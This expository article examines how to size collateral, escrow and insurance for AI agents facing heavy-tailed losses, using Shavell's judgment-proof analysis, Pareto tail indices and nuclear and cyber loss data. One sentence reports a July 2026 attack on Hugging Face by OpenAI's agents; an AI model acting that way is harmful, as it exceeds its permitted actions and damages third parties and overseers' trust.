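# Sizing collateral against heavy-tailed and catastrophic harms

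## What collateral is and why catastrophic losses strain it

Collateral, or a stake, is money that a party posts before an activity and forfeits if the activity causes a stated harm or breaks a stated rule. Landlords have long taken deposits from tenants, and brokers have long demanded margin from traders. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed collateral for AI agents, programs that take actions such as paying invoices or changing databases with little human supervision. The hard part is deciding how much to require. A landlord knows roughly what a ruined carpet costs, but the operator of an AI agent faces many mistakes that will cost little and a few that could cost more than the operator owns. Money also cannot undo some of the possible harm.

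### A purchasing agent with $1 million in escrow

Suppose a firm deploys a purchasing agent, which orders supplies for the firm's clients and pays for them from the clients' accounts. The firm promises that the agent will buy only from merchants on an approved list and will make no payment over $50,000. To back the promise, the firm places $1 million in escrow, which means a neutral third party holds the money and releases it only on conditions everyone agreed to in advance. If the agent keeps to its terms, the firm gets the $1 million back at the end of the year. If the agent sends $300,000 to merchants not on the list, the client receives that amount from the escrow and the firm gets back the remaining $700,000.

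The arrangement has four roles. The firm is the poster, the neutral party is the holder, and the client is the beneficiary. The fourth role is to judge whether the agent broke its terms. The holder, an arbitrator, or in simple cases software can do this, but neither the firm nor the client can do it credibly, since each has a financial stake in the decision.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a working version in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). One of the promises they implemented, to make no payments to unapproved merchants and none above a cap, is almost exactly the purchasing case. A smart contract, a self-executing program on a blockchain, holds the provider's deposit. While the agent works, the provider's software logs every action and sends the user signed fingerprints of the log, so the user can later expose any alteration.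 A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and puts up a small bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider then has three days to hand the log to an independent verifier. A missing or altered log counts as a breach.

The judge in this design makes mistakes. Across three sets of test tasks, the checks caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the team changed the agents to write out user approvals and sensitive actions as structured data, the catch rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%. If a provider keeps its deposit in a fifth or a third of the cases where it should forfeit it, the deposit deters violations less than its size suggests. The payout is a fixed sum per breach, regardless of how much the user lost. In the team's example, a reserve of 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) backs payouts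 of 0.1 ether each, so ten successful claims empty it and an eleventh claimant must wait until the provider deposits more.

A very large stake is expensive for the firm even if the agent never errs. If the firm puts $1 million in escrow, it cannot use that money, which costs it $50,000 a year at an interest rate of 5%. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets in which AI agents trade, contains this trade-off: a larger stake may weaken the temptation to cheat, but it may also make honest operation more expensive. The stake need not be cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists deposits of computing time, and contract rewards that the holder keeps back until someone has verified the work. With these alternatives, the poster gives up something other than cash, but someone still has to decide how large the stake should be.

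### Liability, insurance and reinsurance

Without an escrow, the client could still sue. A court can in principle award the whole loss because it sets the sum after the harm, whereas the parties fix a stake before they know what will happen. But the client can collect only what the defendant still has, and the contract may limit recovery to less than that. Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a client who paid $2,000 a month for the purchasing agent would recover at most $24,000 of its $300,000 loss.

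*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes a stronger case against relying on courts. It argues that because nobody can sue software, a smart contract has to serve as the agreement, the escrow holder and the court. Software can't be sued, but the client can usually find and sue the firm behind it, and so can recover losses from both the stake and the firm. If the purchasing agent misspent $3 million, the client would take the $1 million in escrow at once and seek the other $2 million from the firm.

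With insurance, the firm pays a premium and an insurer promises to pay for covered losses up to a policy limit. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the premium as the insurer's expected loss plus a loading for capital, administration and profit. A firm might pay $30,000 a year for $1 million of cover, which is far cheaper than locking up the whole sum. But because the insurer then bears the cost of a breach, the firm has less reason to prevent one. Insurers call this moral hazard, and they limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer. The scheme in *Quantifying Trust* does something similar by combining insurance with collateral. An underwriter promises to reimburse the user but may demand collateral from the agent's provider, and any forfeited collateral goes towards the reimbursement.

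Reinsurance is insurance that one insurer buys from another, mostly against very large losses or many losses at once. An insurer that sells the firm a $10 million policy might cover the first $2 million of any loss itself and pay a reinsurer to cover the remaining $8 million. Each transfer adds a party with more capital, but every contract still has a limit.

### Expected loss and quantiles

Anyone who sets a stake or a premium needs some estimate of the possible losses and how likely each one is. A probability distribution lists the possible losses with the chance of each. For example, in a group of 100 firms with purchasing agents, 90 might lose nothing in a year, nine might lose $10,000 each and one might lose $1 million. The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its chance. The nine small losses contribute $900 to this average and the large one contributes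 $10,000, for a total of $10,900 per firm.

A quantile, unlike the expected loss, is the sum large enough to cover a chosen share of cases. The 99% quantile in this example is $10,000, because 99 firms in 100 lose that much or less. A stake of $10,000 would cover the losses of those 99 firms in full but would still be smaller than the expected loss. If the remaining firm lost $100 million instead of $1 million, the expected loss would rise to about $1 million, while the 99% quantile would stay at $10,000. A stake sized by a quantile therefore doesn't reflect how bad the remaining cases are.

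### Cars and reactors

Damage to cars is among the least heavy-tailed kinds of loss. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025) reports that about half of American collision claims for 2024 came to less than $5,000, and nine in ten to less than $19,000. The 5.2% of claims at $25,000 or more accounted for 23.8% of the total paid, but no single one could strain an insurer's finances, since a collision claim can hardly exceed the price of the car.

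The yearly totals are just as steady. In the last four quarters covered by Verisk's *2024 Executive Insights* (2024), insurers received 4.5 collision claims for every hundred insured cars, at an average of $7,155, or an expected loss of about $322 per car. The figures for the two periods before that were $306 and $250, so the costliest of the three was only a tenth above their average. Even in the period with the worst ratio, claims came to 81% of premiums. Losses do follow trends. According to IIHS, the American insurers' institute for highway safety, collision losses were 45% higher in 2016 than in 2010. The Insurance Research Council's *U.S. Auto Claim Severity Surged During Pandemic* (2023) describes how claims became much rarer but much more expensive during the pandemic. An insurer can adjust its premiums to follow these changes.

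Nuclear accidents follow a different pattern. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, including every event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage. Fukushima, in March 2011, accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage, more than all the earlier accidents combined.

The worst accidents can cost far more than typical ones. Among accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the median cost is $77 million. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives the expected cost of Fukushima as $170 billion, more than 2,000 times the median. If car damage followed the same proportions, an insurer would occasionally receive a collision claim for $11 million.

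There are two reasons to doubt how much this record proves. The 60% share depends on the cost estimate for a single disaster, and some nuclear experts object that the industry redesigns its plants after every major accident, so the past is no guide to today's reactors. Wheatley and colleagues reply that people and firms in other lines of insurance also learn from accidents, and actuaries still find stable regularities. Their data partly support both sides. Accidents have become less frequent since the 1970s, and the median damage fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the worst accidents became worse relative to the rest. A long run of small, well-handled incidents is therefore weak evidence of how large the next major accident will be.

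Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a survey of the field, cite studies in which the probability of very large cyber losses falls with size about as slowly as that of nuclear losses. It is less clear which pattern losses from AI agents will follow. Most of their recorded mistakes have cost little, though the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much more serious. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, AI researchers and legal scholars, think that rare and severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss if nobody works to control them. This is a forecast, but a stake has to be set before measurements are available.

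### Three difficulties for a finite stake

When losses follow the same pattern as those from reactor accidents, the amount at stake may exceed anyone's wealth. Fukushima cost about $170 billion, or 170,000 times the $1 million in the purchasing agent's escrow. Few companies could pay that much, let alone leave it idle in an account. Insurance cannot cover all of the shortfall either. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above it. For comparison, they put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion and from COVID-19 at $20 trillion.

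The expected loss, the natural starting point for any price, may also be infinite. Chen and Wang illustrate this with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before but half as likely, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected payout is infinite. If an operator owed this payout, no deposit could equal the expected loss.

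Real losses must stop somewhere because the world contains a finite amount of money, but the expected loss then depends on a ceiling that somebody has to guess. If the payout in the coin game stops growing at about $1 million, the expected loss is $21. A ceiling of about $1 billion makes it $31, and one of about $1 trillion makes it $41. The expected loss rises slowly with the ceiling in this game, but much faster where large losses are more common. Past data do not settle the figure either, because the average observed loss need not converge as the record grows. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because such models often fit the data better, and because cutting them off at some maximum can give unstable or misleading results.

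Money cannot repair some harms. The escrow can return the client's $300,000, but it cannot make customer records secret again once the agent has sent them to strangers. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua and colleagues observe that users must hand over funds, credentials or data before they can check the result, and that misuse or disclosure may then be irreversible, which makes the total loss hard to bound in advance. Deaths are the clearest case, because no payment compensates the person who died. Wheatley and colleagues value each death at $6 million so that they can add up and compare nuclear accidents in dollars. They took the figure from the low end of those that American agencies use, and they concede that the method is imperfect and controversial.

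The most extreme case is extinction, and Trout and colleagues write that "no institution can insure extinction risks". No one would be left to receive the money. Collateral might still make the party posting it more careful, but the amount needed for that could be far smaller than the loss.

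## Deterring misconduct and compensating victims need different sums

A stake can discourage misconduct by the party that posts it, and it can compensate the people that party harms. The amount needed for each purpose has to be calculated separately, and either amount can be a hundred times the other.

Suppose a merchant outside the purchasing firm's approved list secretly offers the firm $100,000 to place orders with the merchant. The merchant's parts are counterfeit and will do $20 million of damage to the clients' machinery. The deterrence stake is the smallest sum that makes accepting the bribe unprofitable for the firm. The compensation stake is the sum needed to pay the clients, here $20 million. When the size of the harm is uncertain, whoever sets the compensation stake must choose how much of the range of possible losses to cover.

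### Deliberate misconduct

Call the firm's gain from cheating G, its stake B, and the probability that it forfeits the stake after cheating p. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about its average result, expects to lose p × B by cheating. The stake deters it if

p × B ≥ G, or equivalently B ≥ G / p.

If half of all cheating is detected, the stake needed to deter a $100,000 bribe is $200,000. The formula does not include the clients' harm, H, because the firm weighs only its own gains and losses. The same $200,000 would deter it just as well if the parts did $2 billion of damage.

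The formula assumes that the firm keeps the bribe even if it gets caught. If a court took the bribe back, a stake of $100,000 would be enough. The sum needed is also lower if the firm is risk-averse or would face lawsuits, prosecution or lost customers.

Mistakes by the judge raise the stake needed for deterrence. At the Carnegie Mellon prototype's rates, with 63.6% of violations caught and 6.7% false alarms, cheating adds only 56.9 percentage points to the chance of forfeiture, because an honest firm also risks its stake. The stake needed to deter the bribe is then about $176,000, compared with $157,000 if there were no false alarms. With the $176,000 stake, an honest firm would lose an average of nearly $12,000 to false alarms on the same job.

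When misconduct is hard to detect, the stake needed to deter it can be much larger than the harm. If a firm can steal $100,000 from a client with a 1% chance of discovery, deterring the theft takes a stake of $10 million, though $100,000 would repay the client. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that legal economists had used the same terms for wrongdoers who escape detection and wrongdoers who cannot pay, and propose keeping the two separate. Escrow guarantees payment up to the size of the deposit, but it does not help anyone discover the theft. A larger stake can make up for poor detection only up to the amount the poster can raise.

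Someone also has to estimate the gain, and a small underestimate can leave misconduct profitable. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) compare penalties equal to the wrongdoer's gain with penalties equal to the victim's harm in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. If an act brings in $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, a gain-based penalty leaves the wrongdoer $50 ahead, whether the victim lost $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based penalty leaves far more room for error. If the court estimated a $200,000 harm at only $20,000, the penalty would still be 20 times the gain.

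In their example, a million people have gains and harms that each range from $1 to $100. When the court's estimates are off by at most $1, society loses 32% of the best attainable result under gain-based penalties and less than 1% under harm-based penalties. Even if the estimates of harm are off by as much as $25, the loss under harm-based penalties is only 4%.

This is a good reason not to set a stake exactly at the estimated gain, but a safety margin fixes most of the problem. Polinsky and Shavell suggest a margin themselves, partly because smaller penalties cost less to impose. They report that in American injury cases other than car accidents, the parties spent nearly a dollar on legal costs for every dollar of liability. The margin also has to allow for errors in estimating the chance of detection. If the bribe could be as high as $300,000 and the chance of detection as low as one in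 four, the stake should be $1.2 million. That is six times the original figure but only 6% of the clients' $20 million loss.

### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

An operator can also cause harm unintentionally by testing too little or leaving out a safeguard, which is tempting because it saves money or effort. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when the careless party is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it causes, so the threat of liability does not fully deter it.

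In his model, a party chooses how much care to take, at a cost of x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, q(x), but each extra unit of care lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes a fixed harm H. From society's point of view, the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + q(x) × H,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

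A party that owns less than H does a different calculation, because it cannot lose more than it has. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes this as a formula. If the stake B is all that the poster can lose, the poster minimises

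x + q(x) × min(H, B),

where min(H, B) is the smaller of the two sums. When the stake is smaller than the harm, a reduction in the accident probability is worth less to the poster than to society, and the poster takes too little care. The smaller the stake, the less care it takes. The 1986 model also has a level of assets below which the party takes no care at all.

If a court can reach the poster's other assets, the poster already has more to lose than B, and putting some of those assets in escrow adds little deterrence. Escrow makes more difference where a contract caps the poster's liability, or where its owners would otherwise keep their money out of the court's reach, for instance by running the agent through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

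Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may build a plant that isn't worth the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of the problem from studies of environmental liability, though he thinks it matters for companies with considerable assets only in large catastrophes. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes an extreme version for AI developers, since few parties, if any, could pay for the worst catastrophes, including extinction. One proposed remedy is to charge punitive damages for near misses.

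### A $1 million precaution against a $10 billion accident

Suppose an operator's agents could cause an accident costing $10 billion, and the operator has posted a $100 million stake that it forfeits if the accident happens. The probability of an accident is 1% a year, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would cut it to 0.5%.

The precaution is well worth its cost to society, because it prevents 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, of expected harm a year. But the operator's own expected loss falls only from $1 million to $500,000, so it won't spend $1 million on the precaution. With a stake of $200 million, its expected loss would fall from $2 million to $1 million, which would just cover the cost.

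In general, the stake must be at least the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in the accident probability. As a share of the harm, the stake needed equals the precaution's cost as a share of the expected harm it prevents. Here the precaution costs 2% of the $50 million it prevents, and $200 million is 2% of $10 billion. Precautions that also halve the probability but cost more need much larger stakes:

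| Yearly cost of the precaution | Expected harm prevented per year | Stake needed | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50 million | $200 million | 2% |
| $10 million | $50 million | $2 billion | 20% |
| $40 million | $50 million | $8 billion | 80% |

If the precaution cost more than $50 million, society would be better off without it, so there is no reason to set the stake above the harm. Shavell gives an example from the middle of this range, in which the harm is 100 and care costing 2.49 lowers the probability of harm from 15% to 10%. A party with 50 at stake takes care because doing so reduces its expected loss by 2.5, but a party with 20 at stake doesn't, because the reduction would be only 1.

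Whether a precaution is cheap depends on its cost relative to the risk it removes. Once the operator has halved the risk, its next $1 million might lower the probability only from 0.5% to 0.48%. That would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but the operator would have reason to spend the money only if it had at least $5 billion at stake. A modest stake therefore gives the operator reason to adopt the obvious safeguards, but not many of the later ones that are also worthwhile. For AI agents, a modest stake could achieve a good deal if payment caps and human approval for irreversible actions remove most of the risk, but much less if making the agents safe takes years of expensive research.

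The cost of tying up money also grows with the stake. At 5% interest, an idle $200 million costs the operator $10 million a year, which is ten times the cost of the precaution but well below the $50 million of harm the precaution prevents. An $8 billion stake would cost $400 million a year to secure a $40 million precaution that leaves society only $10 million better off. Holding the stake in an account that earns interest would reduce this cost, but stakes close to the full harm would remain hard to justify by deterrence alone.

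A stake large enough to induce the precaution may still fail to stop a business that does more harm than good. Leaving aside the cost of tying up the money, the careful operator with $200 million at stake pays $1 million a year for the precaution and expects to forfeit another $1 million. It will run its agents if they earn more than $2 million a year. But its activity still causes $50 million of expected harm a year, so society gains only if the benefits exceed $51 million. Shavell's utility likewise builds a plant that isn't worth the risk.

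### Strict liability and negligence

The $10 billion example uses strict liability, under which a party pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In Shavell's model, either rule leads to the right level of care if the party is risk-neutral and can pay in full. If it can't pay in full, the negligence rule can work better.

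In the $10 billion example, the precaution lowers the chance of forfeiting the stake from 1% to 0.5% under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, the chance falls from 1% to zero, because a careful operator keeps its stake even if an accident happens. The expected saving is twice as large, so with a $100 million stake it is enough to cover the cost of the precaution. In Shavell's general result, parties with very few assets take too little care under both rules. At a higher range of assets, still below the size of the harm, they take the right amount of care under negligence but too little under strict liability.

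An escrow that the poster loses only for breaking a stated rule works much like a negligence rule. The purchasing firm, for example, loses money for paying an unapproved merchant but not for every purchase that turns out badly. But somebody must name the right precautions in advance and check whether the firm took them. The firm has no reason to use a better safeguard that it knows of but the contract doesn't require. It also pays nothing towards accidents that happen despite its care, so it has even less reason to limit a dangerous activity.

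Shavell's comparison assumes that care is effort, which does not reduce the money available to pay victims. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, the ranking reverses when care costs money, and strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Trout describes a related point by the economist Randolph Beard. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, part of what it spends on care would otherwise have gone to victims, which makes care cheaper for the firm. Shavell accepts this but notes that it matters less when accidents are unlikely, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes. Neither point affects the $10 billion example, because the operator cannot spend the escrowed money and pays for the precaution from other funds.

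### Why not require the full harm?

Shavell shows that the best asset requirement for operators is lower than the harm they might cause, even when holding assets costs nothing. Requiring assets equal to the full harm would keep out some operators whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Operators whose assets fall only slightly short of the harm already behave almost as they should, so society loses very little by admitting them.

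His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An operator willing to pay $100,000 for the risk ought to be allowed to run the plant, but a requirement to hold $2 million might prevent it from doing so.

Compulsory insurance would let such an operator take part by paying a premium, and it can also strengthen the incentive to take care if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. In an example from Shavell's 2005 paper, a person with $100,000 and no insurance saves $100 in expected losses by cutting the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects the risk, the same reduction saves $500.

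If the insurer cannot observe how careful the policyholder is, moral hazard can outweigh this benefit. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. With its own $200 million at risk, the utility might have paid for better training and more frequent inspections, but once insured it may skip them if they would not lower its premium. Similarly, when an insurer or lender provides collateral on an operator's behalf, the operator has little to lose unless that backer monitors it or can recover the money from it.

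### Harms that money cannot undo

When a machine is destroyed, one payment can both deter misconduct and compensate the victim. According to FindLaw, paying the market price of a destroyed good under strict liability gives the injurer the right incentive and protects the owner against the risk. The owner can buy another machine, and the injurer bears the whole loss. A death has no market price, and even a very large compensation stake can replace only the income the family has lost.

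Forfeiture can still deter misconduct. An operator that stands to lose $200 million has the same reason to be careful whether the money would go to bereaved families, the state or safety research. Collateral held for deterrence therefore need not go to the victims or match any estimate of their losses.

Wrongful-death damages and fines differ in this way. Many American courts base wrongful-death damages largely on what the survivors lose, such as financial support and household services. The damages can therefore be low when the victim was a child or a retired person without dependants, even though preventing the death was just as important. A fine goes to the state, and lawmakers can base it on how much society should be willing to spend to prevent a death.

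Suppose a fatal accident would cost a family $1 million in lost support, and a $200,000 precaution would reduce the chance of the accident by ten percentage points. At $6 million per death, the figure Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, the precaution is worth $600,000. A firm that expects to pay only the family's $1 million doesn't take the precaution, because it would cut the firm's expected payments by only $100,000. If the firm would also owe a $1 million fine, with the family still receiving $1 million, the precaution would cut its expected payments by $200,000, just enough to cover the cost.

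The law could give the whole $2 million to the family without weakening the deterrent. But there is a practical reason to limit what a client receives from an AI agent's escrow. A client who would collect far more than its loss might provoke or invent a breach. Polinsky and Shavell make a milder version of this point, that victims take more care when they have more to lose. The contract could pay the client's measurable loss and send the rest elsewhere. Clients would still need some reward for reporting breaches, because detection depends on them.

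A failure of deterrence is also worse when the escrow cannot remedy the harm. This is a reason to add a larger safety margin to the stake and to require human approval before the most dangerous actions.

### Victims whom a deterrence stake leaves unpaid

A stake designed only for deterrence may deter carelessness as well as any stake could and still leave victims without adequate payment. Even with the precaution, the operator in the $10 billion example has a 0.5% chance of an accident each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. If the accident happens, the victims share $200 million and recover two cents for every dollar they lost. If the operator forfeits its stake only for negligence, the victims get nothing, because the operator took the required precaution.

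The usual reply is that one fund can deter misconduct and another can compensate victims. Shavell treats compensation as a distinct problem and observes that well-informed people can insure themselves against injurers who cannot pay. Where they don't, a government can require them to buy insurance or can set up a public fund. Some American states, for example, require drivers to insure against accidents with uninsured motorists, and New Jersey and New York set up funds for car-accident victims who could not collect what they were owed. A similar fund for AI accidents could pay anyone who proved a loss, without waiting for a decision on whether the operator had broken a rule.

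Cost is another argument for separating deterrence from compensation. A 2002 industry study that Shavell cites found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid through the American tort system, with much of the rest going to lawyers. He suspects that governments impose asset and insurance requirements mainly to secure compensation, but he thinks their effect on behaviour may be the better justification.

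This reply is persuasive only if the second fund exists and has enough money. If taxpayers finance it, they subsidise the operator, which still pays little for the $50 million of expected harm it causes each year. If potential victims must insure themselves, they pay for a risk created by an operator they never dealt with. Charging the operator $50 million a year would be fairer, but somebody would have to estimate the probability and size of an accident that has never happened.

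The fund also needs far more money than the stake provides. After a $10 billion accident, a $200 million stake would leave the fund with $9.8 billion to cover. If the accident cost $100 billion, the same stake would still be enough to induce the $1 million precaution, but the fund would have to cover $99.8 billion.

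## How much of a heavy-tailed loss a finite stake covers

In the $10 billion example, the victims recovered 2% of their losses. How typical this is depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. If their frequency falls slowly with size, a stake can pay nearly every claim in full and still cover less than half of the expected loss, sometimes only a negligible part.

### The Pareto distribution

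The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest loss, θ, and the probability that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose the smallest possible loss is $1 million. At α = 2, one accident in 10,000 costs more than $100 million. At α = 0.7, one in 25 exceeds that amount, and about one in 630 costs more than $10 billion.

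Few kinds of loss follow this formula down to the smallest cases, so modellers usually apply it only above some threshold, which θ then represents. Theory gives a reason to expect a similar formula to hold there. As Chen and Wang explain, if the distribution of the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold converges as the threshold rises, it converges to a generalized Pareto distribution. This family includes both thin and heavy tails, so data are needed to determine which kind a given activity has.

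### The covered share

A stake B pays the whole loss if the loss is no larger than B, and pays B otherwise. To find its expected payment, take the stake one dollar at a time. An accident uses up the dollar at level x only if the loss exceeds x. Every accident uses the first θ dollars, and each later dollar counts in proportion to its chance of being needed:

E[min(X, B)] = θ + ∫ (θ/x)^α dx, with x running from θ to B,

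which for any α other than 1 comes to

θ/(α − 1) × [α − (θ/B)^(α−1)].

If α is above 1, the last term vanishes as B grows, and the whole expected loss is αθ/(α − 1). Dividing the expected payment by this gives the share of the expected loss that the stake covers:

covered share = 1 − (1/α)(θ/B)^(α−1).

The share of the expected loss that the stake covers does not depend on how often accidents happen, provided the poster refills the stake after each one. Halving the number of accidents halves both the expected loss and the part the stake pays.

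| Tail index α | Expected loss per accident | Chance that a loss exceeds 100θ | Share covered by a stake of 100θ | Stake needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2θ | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 5θ |
| 1.5 | 3θ | 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 44θ |
| 1.2 | 6θ | 1 in 250 | 67% | 40,000θ |
| 1.1 | 11θ | 1 in 160 | 43% | 3.9 billion θ |

At α = 1.1, a stake of 100θ fully covers more than 99% of accidents but less than half of the expected loss. To halve the uncovered share, the poster has to double the stake at α = 2, quadruple it at 1.5 and multiply it by 1,024 at 1.1. If the smallest loss, θ, is $1 million, covering 90% of the expected loss at α = 1.1 would take $3.9 quadrillion, which is more than the world's total wealth.

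### Tail indices of 1 and below

We can divide the loss into layers, each running from some amount to ten times that amount. At α = 1.5, each layer adds about a third as much to the expected loss as the one below it, so the total is finite. At α = 1, every layer adds 2.3θ, so the total grows without limit, as it does in the coin game.

At α = 0.7, each tenfold layer of loss adds twice as much to the mean loss as the layer below it. With a smallest loss of $1 million, the layer from $1 million to $10 million adds $3.3 million, the next adds $6.6 million and the next $13.2 million. A $1 billion stake covers these three layers and the first $1 million, an expected payment of about $24 million per accident. The layers above $1 billion add up to infinity, so no finite stake covers a positive share of the mean.

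The stake still pays for 99.2% of accidents in full, but it covers none of the loss above its own size, and that excess makes up most of the average loss. The sum needed to deter carelessness is a separate calculation.

### Estimating the index from the largest losses

A common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. Take the k largest losses on record, X₁ down to Xₖ, and compute

1/α = the average of log(Xⱼ/Xₖ) over the k losses.

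For Pareto losses, the logarithm of the ratio of loss to threshold averages 1/α, so wide gaps between the largest losses imply a small α. If the five largest losses are $30 million, $4 million, $2 million, $1.5 million and $1 million, the estimate of α is 0.85, which implies an infinite expected loss. If only the largest loss were different, at $8 million, the estimate would be 1.10, and a stake of 100 times the smallest of the five losses would cover 43% of the expected loss.

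The standard error of the estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of k. Distinguishing an index of 0.9 from 1 with 95% confidence therefore takes more than 300 extreme losses. Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of a record, so the record would need at least 6,000 losses. Including smaller losses reduces the standard error but brings in ordinary cases that may not follow the same law.

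Analysts handle this trade-off by looking for a level stretch in a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every value of k. The curve levels off near 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never levels off for one set of AT&T stock data. The method can also give misleading estimates when losses depend on one another, which is a concern for AI agents that share the same faults.

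### Nuclear accidents

Chen and Wang quote a range of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents from Hofert and Wüthrich's *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (2013), which uses data on 102 accidents, 61 of them with losses above $20 million. Hofert and Wüthrich's Hill plot gives that range, but their other methods give estimates from 0.56 to 0.73 for the same losses. They also found a break in the pattern, and the 19 accidents above it give 0.72 to 0.79.

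The estimate of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 and does not rule out a finite mean. The estimate from all 61 losses does rule it out, but only if accidents costing $20 million follow the same distribution as disasters. Hofert and Wüthrich also used an early figure of $28 billion for Fukushima. Replacing only that figure with the later $170 billion would lower the estimate from 0.79 to about 0.73.

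Other estimates of the tail index for nuclear accidents also vary but stay below 1. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) reports 0.49 from the 64 largest losses in its dataset, 0.76 from the 31 largest and 0.57 from the 13 largest. Wheatley and colleagues put the index at 0.5 to 0.6 for accidents since 1980. Several of these studies rely on records that Benjamin Sovacool compiled or helped to compile, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be.

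In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) estimated a tail index of about 0.7 from 99 nuclear events. The rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but they found no significant change in the shape of the tail. Wheatley and colleagues, with more data, found that the tail became heavier after Three Mile Island. On either account, the industry reduced the number of accidents, but a given stake would cover no larger a share of the expected loss.

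Sornette and colleagues also compared the accident record with engineers' risk models, which predicted a much thinner tail. For accidents above $1 billion, the predicted frequencies were too low by a factor of about a hundred. The comparison may be unfair to current models, because it uses curves from the 1950s and 1970s that specialists already suspected of understating extreme events. Even so, it is a reason not to size a stake from a list of foreseen failures.

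Their explanation for the heavy tail is a cascade. An initial fault does some damage, and with probability β it breaks through to a further stage, which multiplies the damage by a factor Λ. The same can then happen again. When β and Λ are the same at every stage and Λ is above 1, the tail index is

α = log(1/β) / log Λ.

If each stage of an accident has a one-half chance of leading to another, and each new stage triples the damage, the tail exponent α is 0.63. Preventing initial faults does not change α. Cutting the chance of escalation from a half to a quarter raises α to 1.26, and a stake of 100θ would then cover about three quarters of the expected loss. The model is deliberately crude, but it suggests that containing accidents increases the share of expected loss a stake covers more than preventing them does.

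### Cyber, banking and earthquake losses

For cyber losses, Chen and Wang again quote 0.6 to 0.7, based partly on *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019). Eling and Wirfs took cyber cases from a database of operational losses and modelled everyday incidents separately from extreme ones.

Later work shows that evidence on cost is limited. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) used a database of 111,253 incidents, of which only 5,789 had a known financial loss after cleaning. They conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases. But when they measured malicious incidents by the number of accounts affected, two rules for choosing the threshold gave tail indices of 0.84 and 1.29. If dollar losses had the same indices, a stake of 100θ would cover none of the mean under the first rule and 80% under the second.

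*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) counts victims because dollar figures are scarce. It uses a language model to find more than 150 events with several victims each in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The reported exponent of 1.74 describes the probability density, so the tail index is one less, or 0.74. Using 1.74 as the tail index would wrongly imply that a stake of 100θ covers 98% of the expected loss.

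The index could be higher for dollars than for victims. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches grow. If an event's cost rose with the 0.7 power of its victim count, an index of 0.74 for victims would become 1.06 for dollars, and the mean cost would be finite. Their tests also do not rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail and always has a finite mean.

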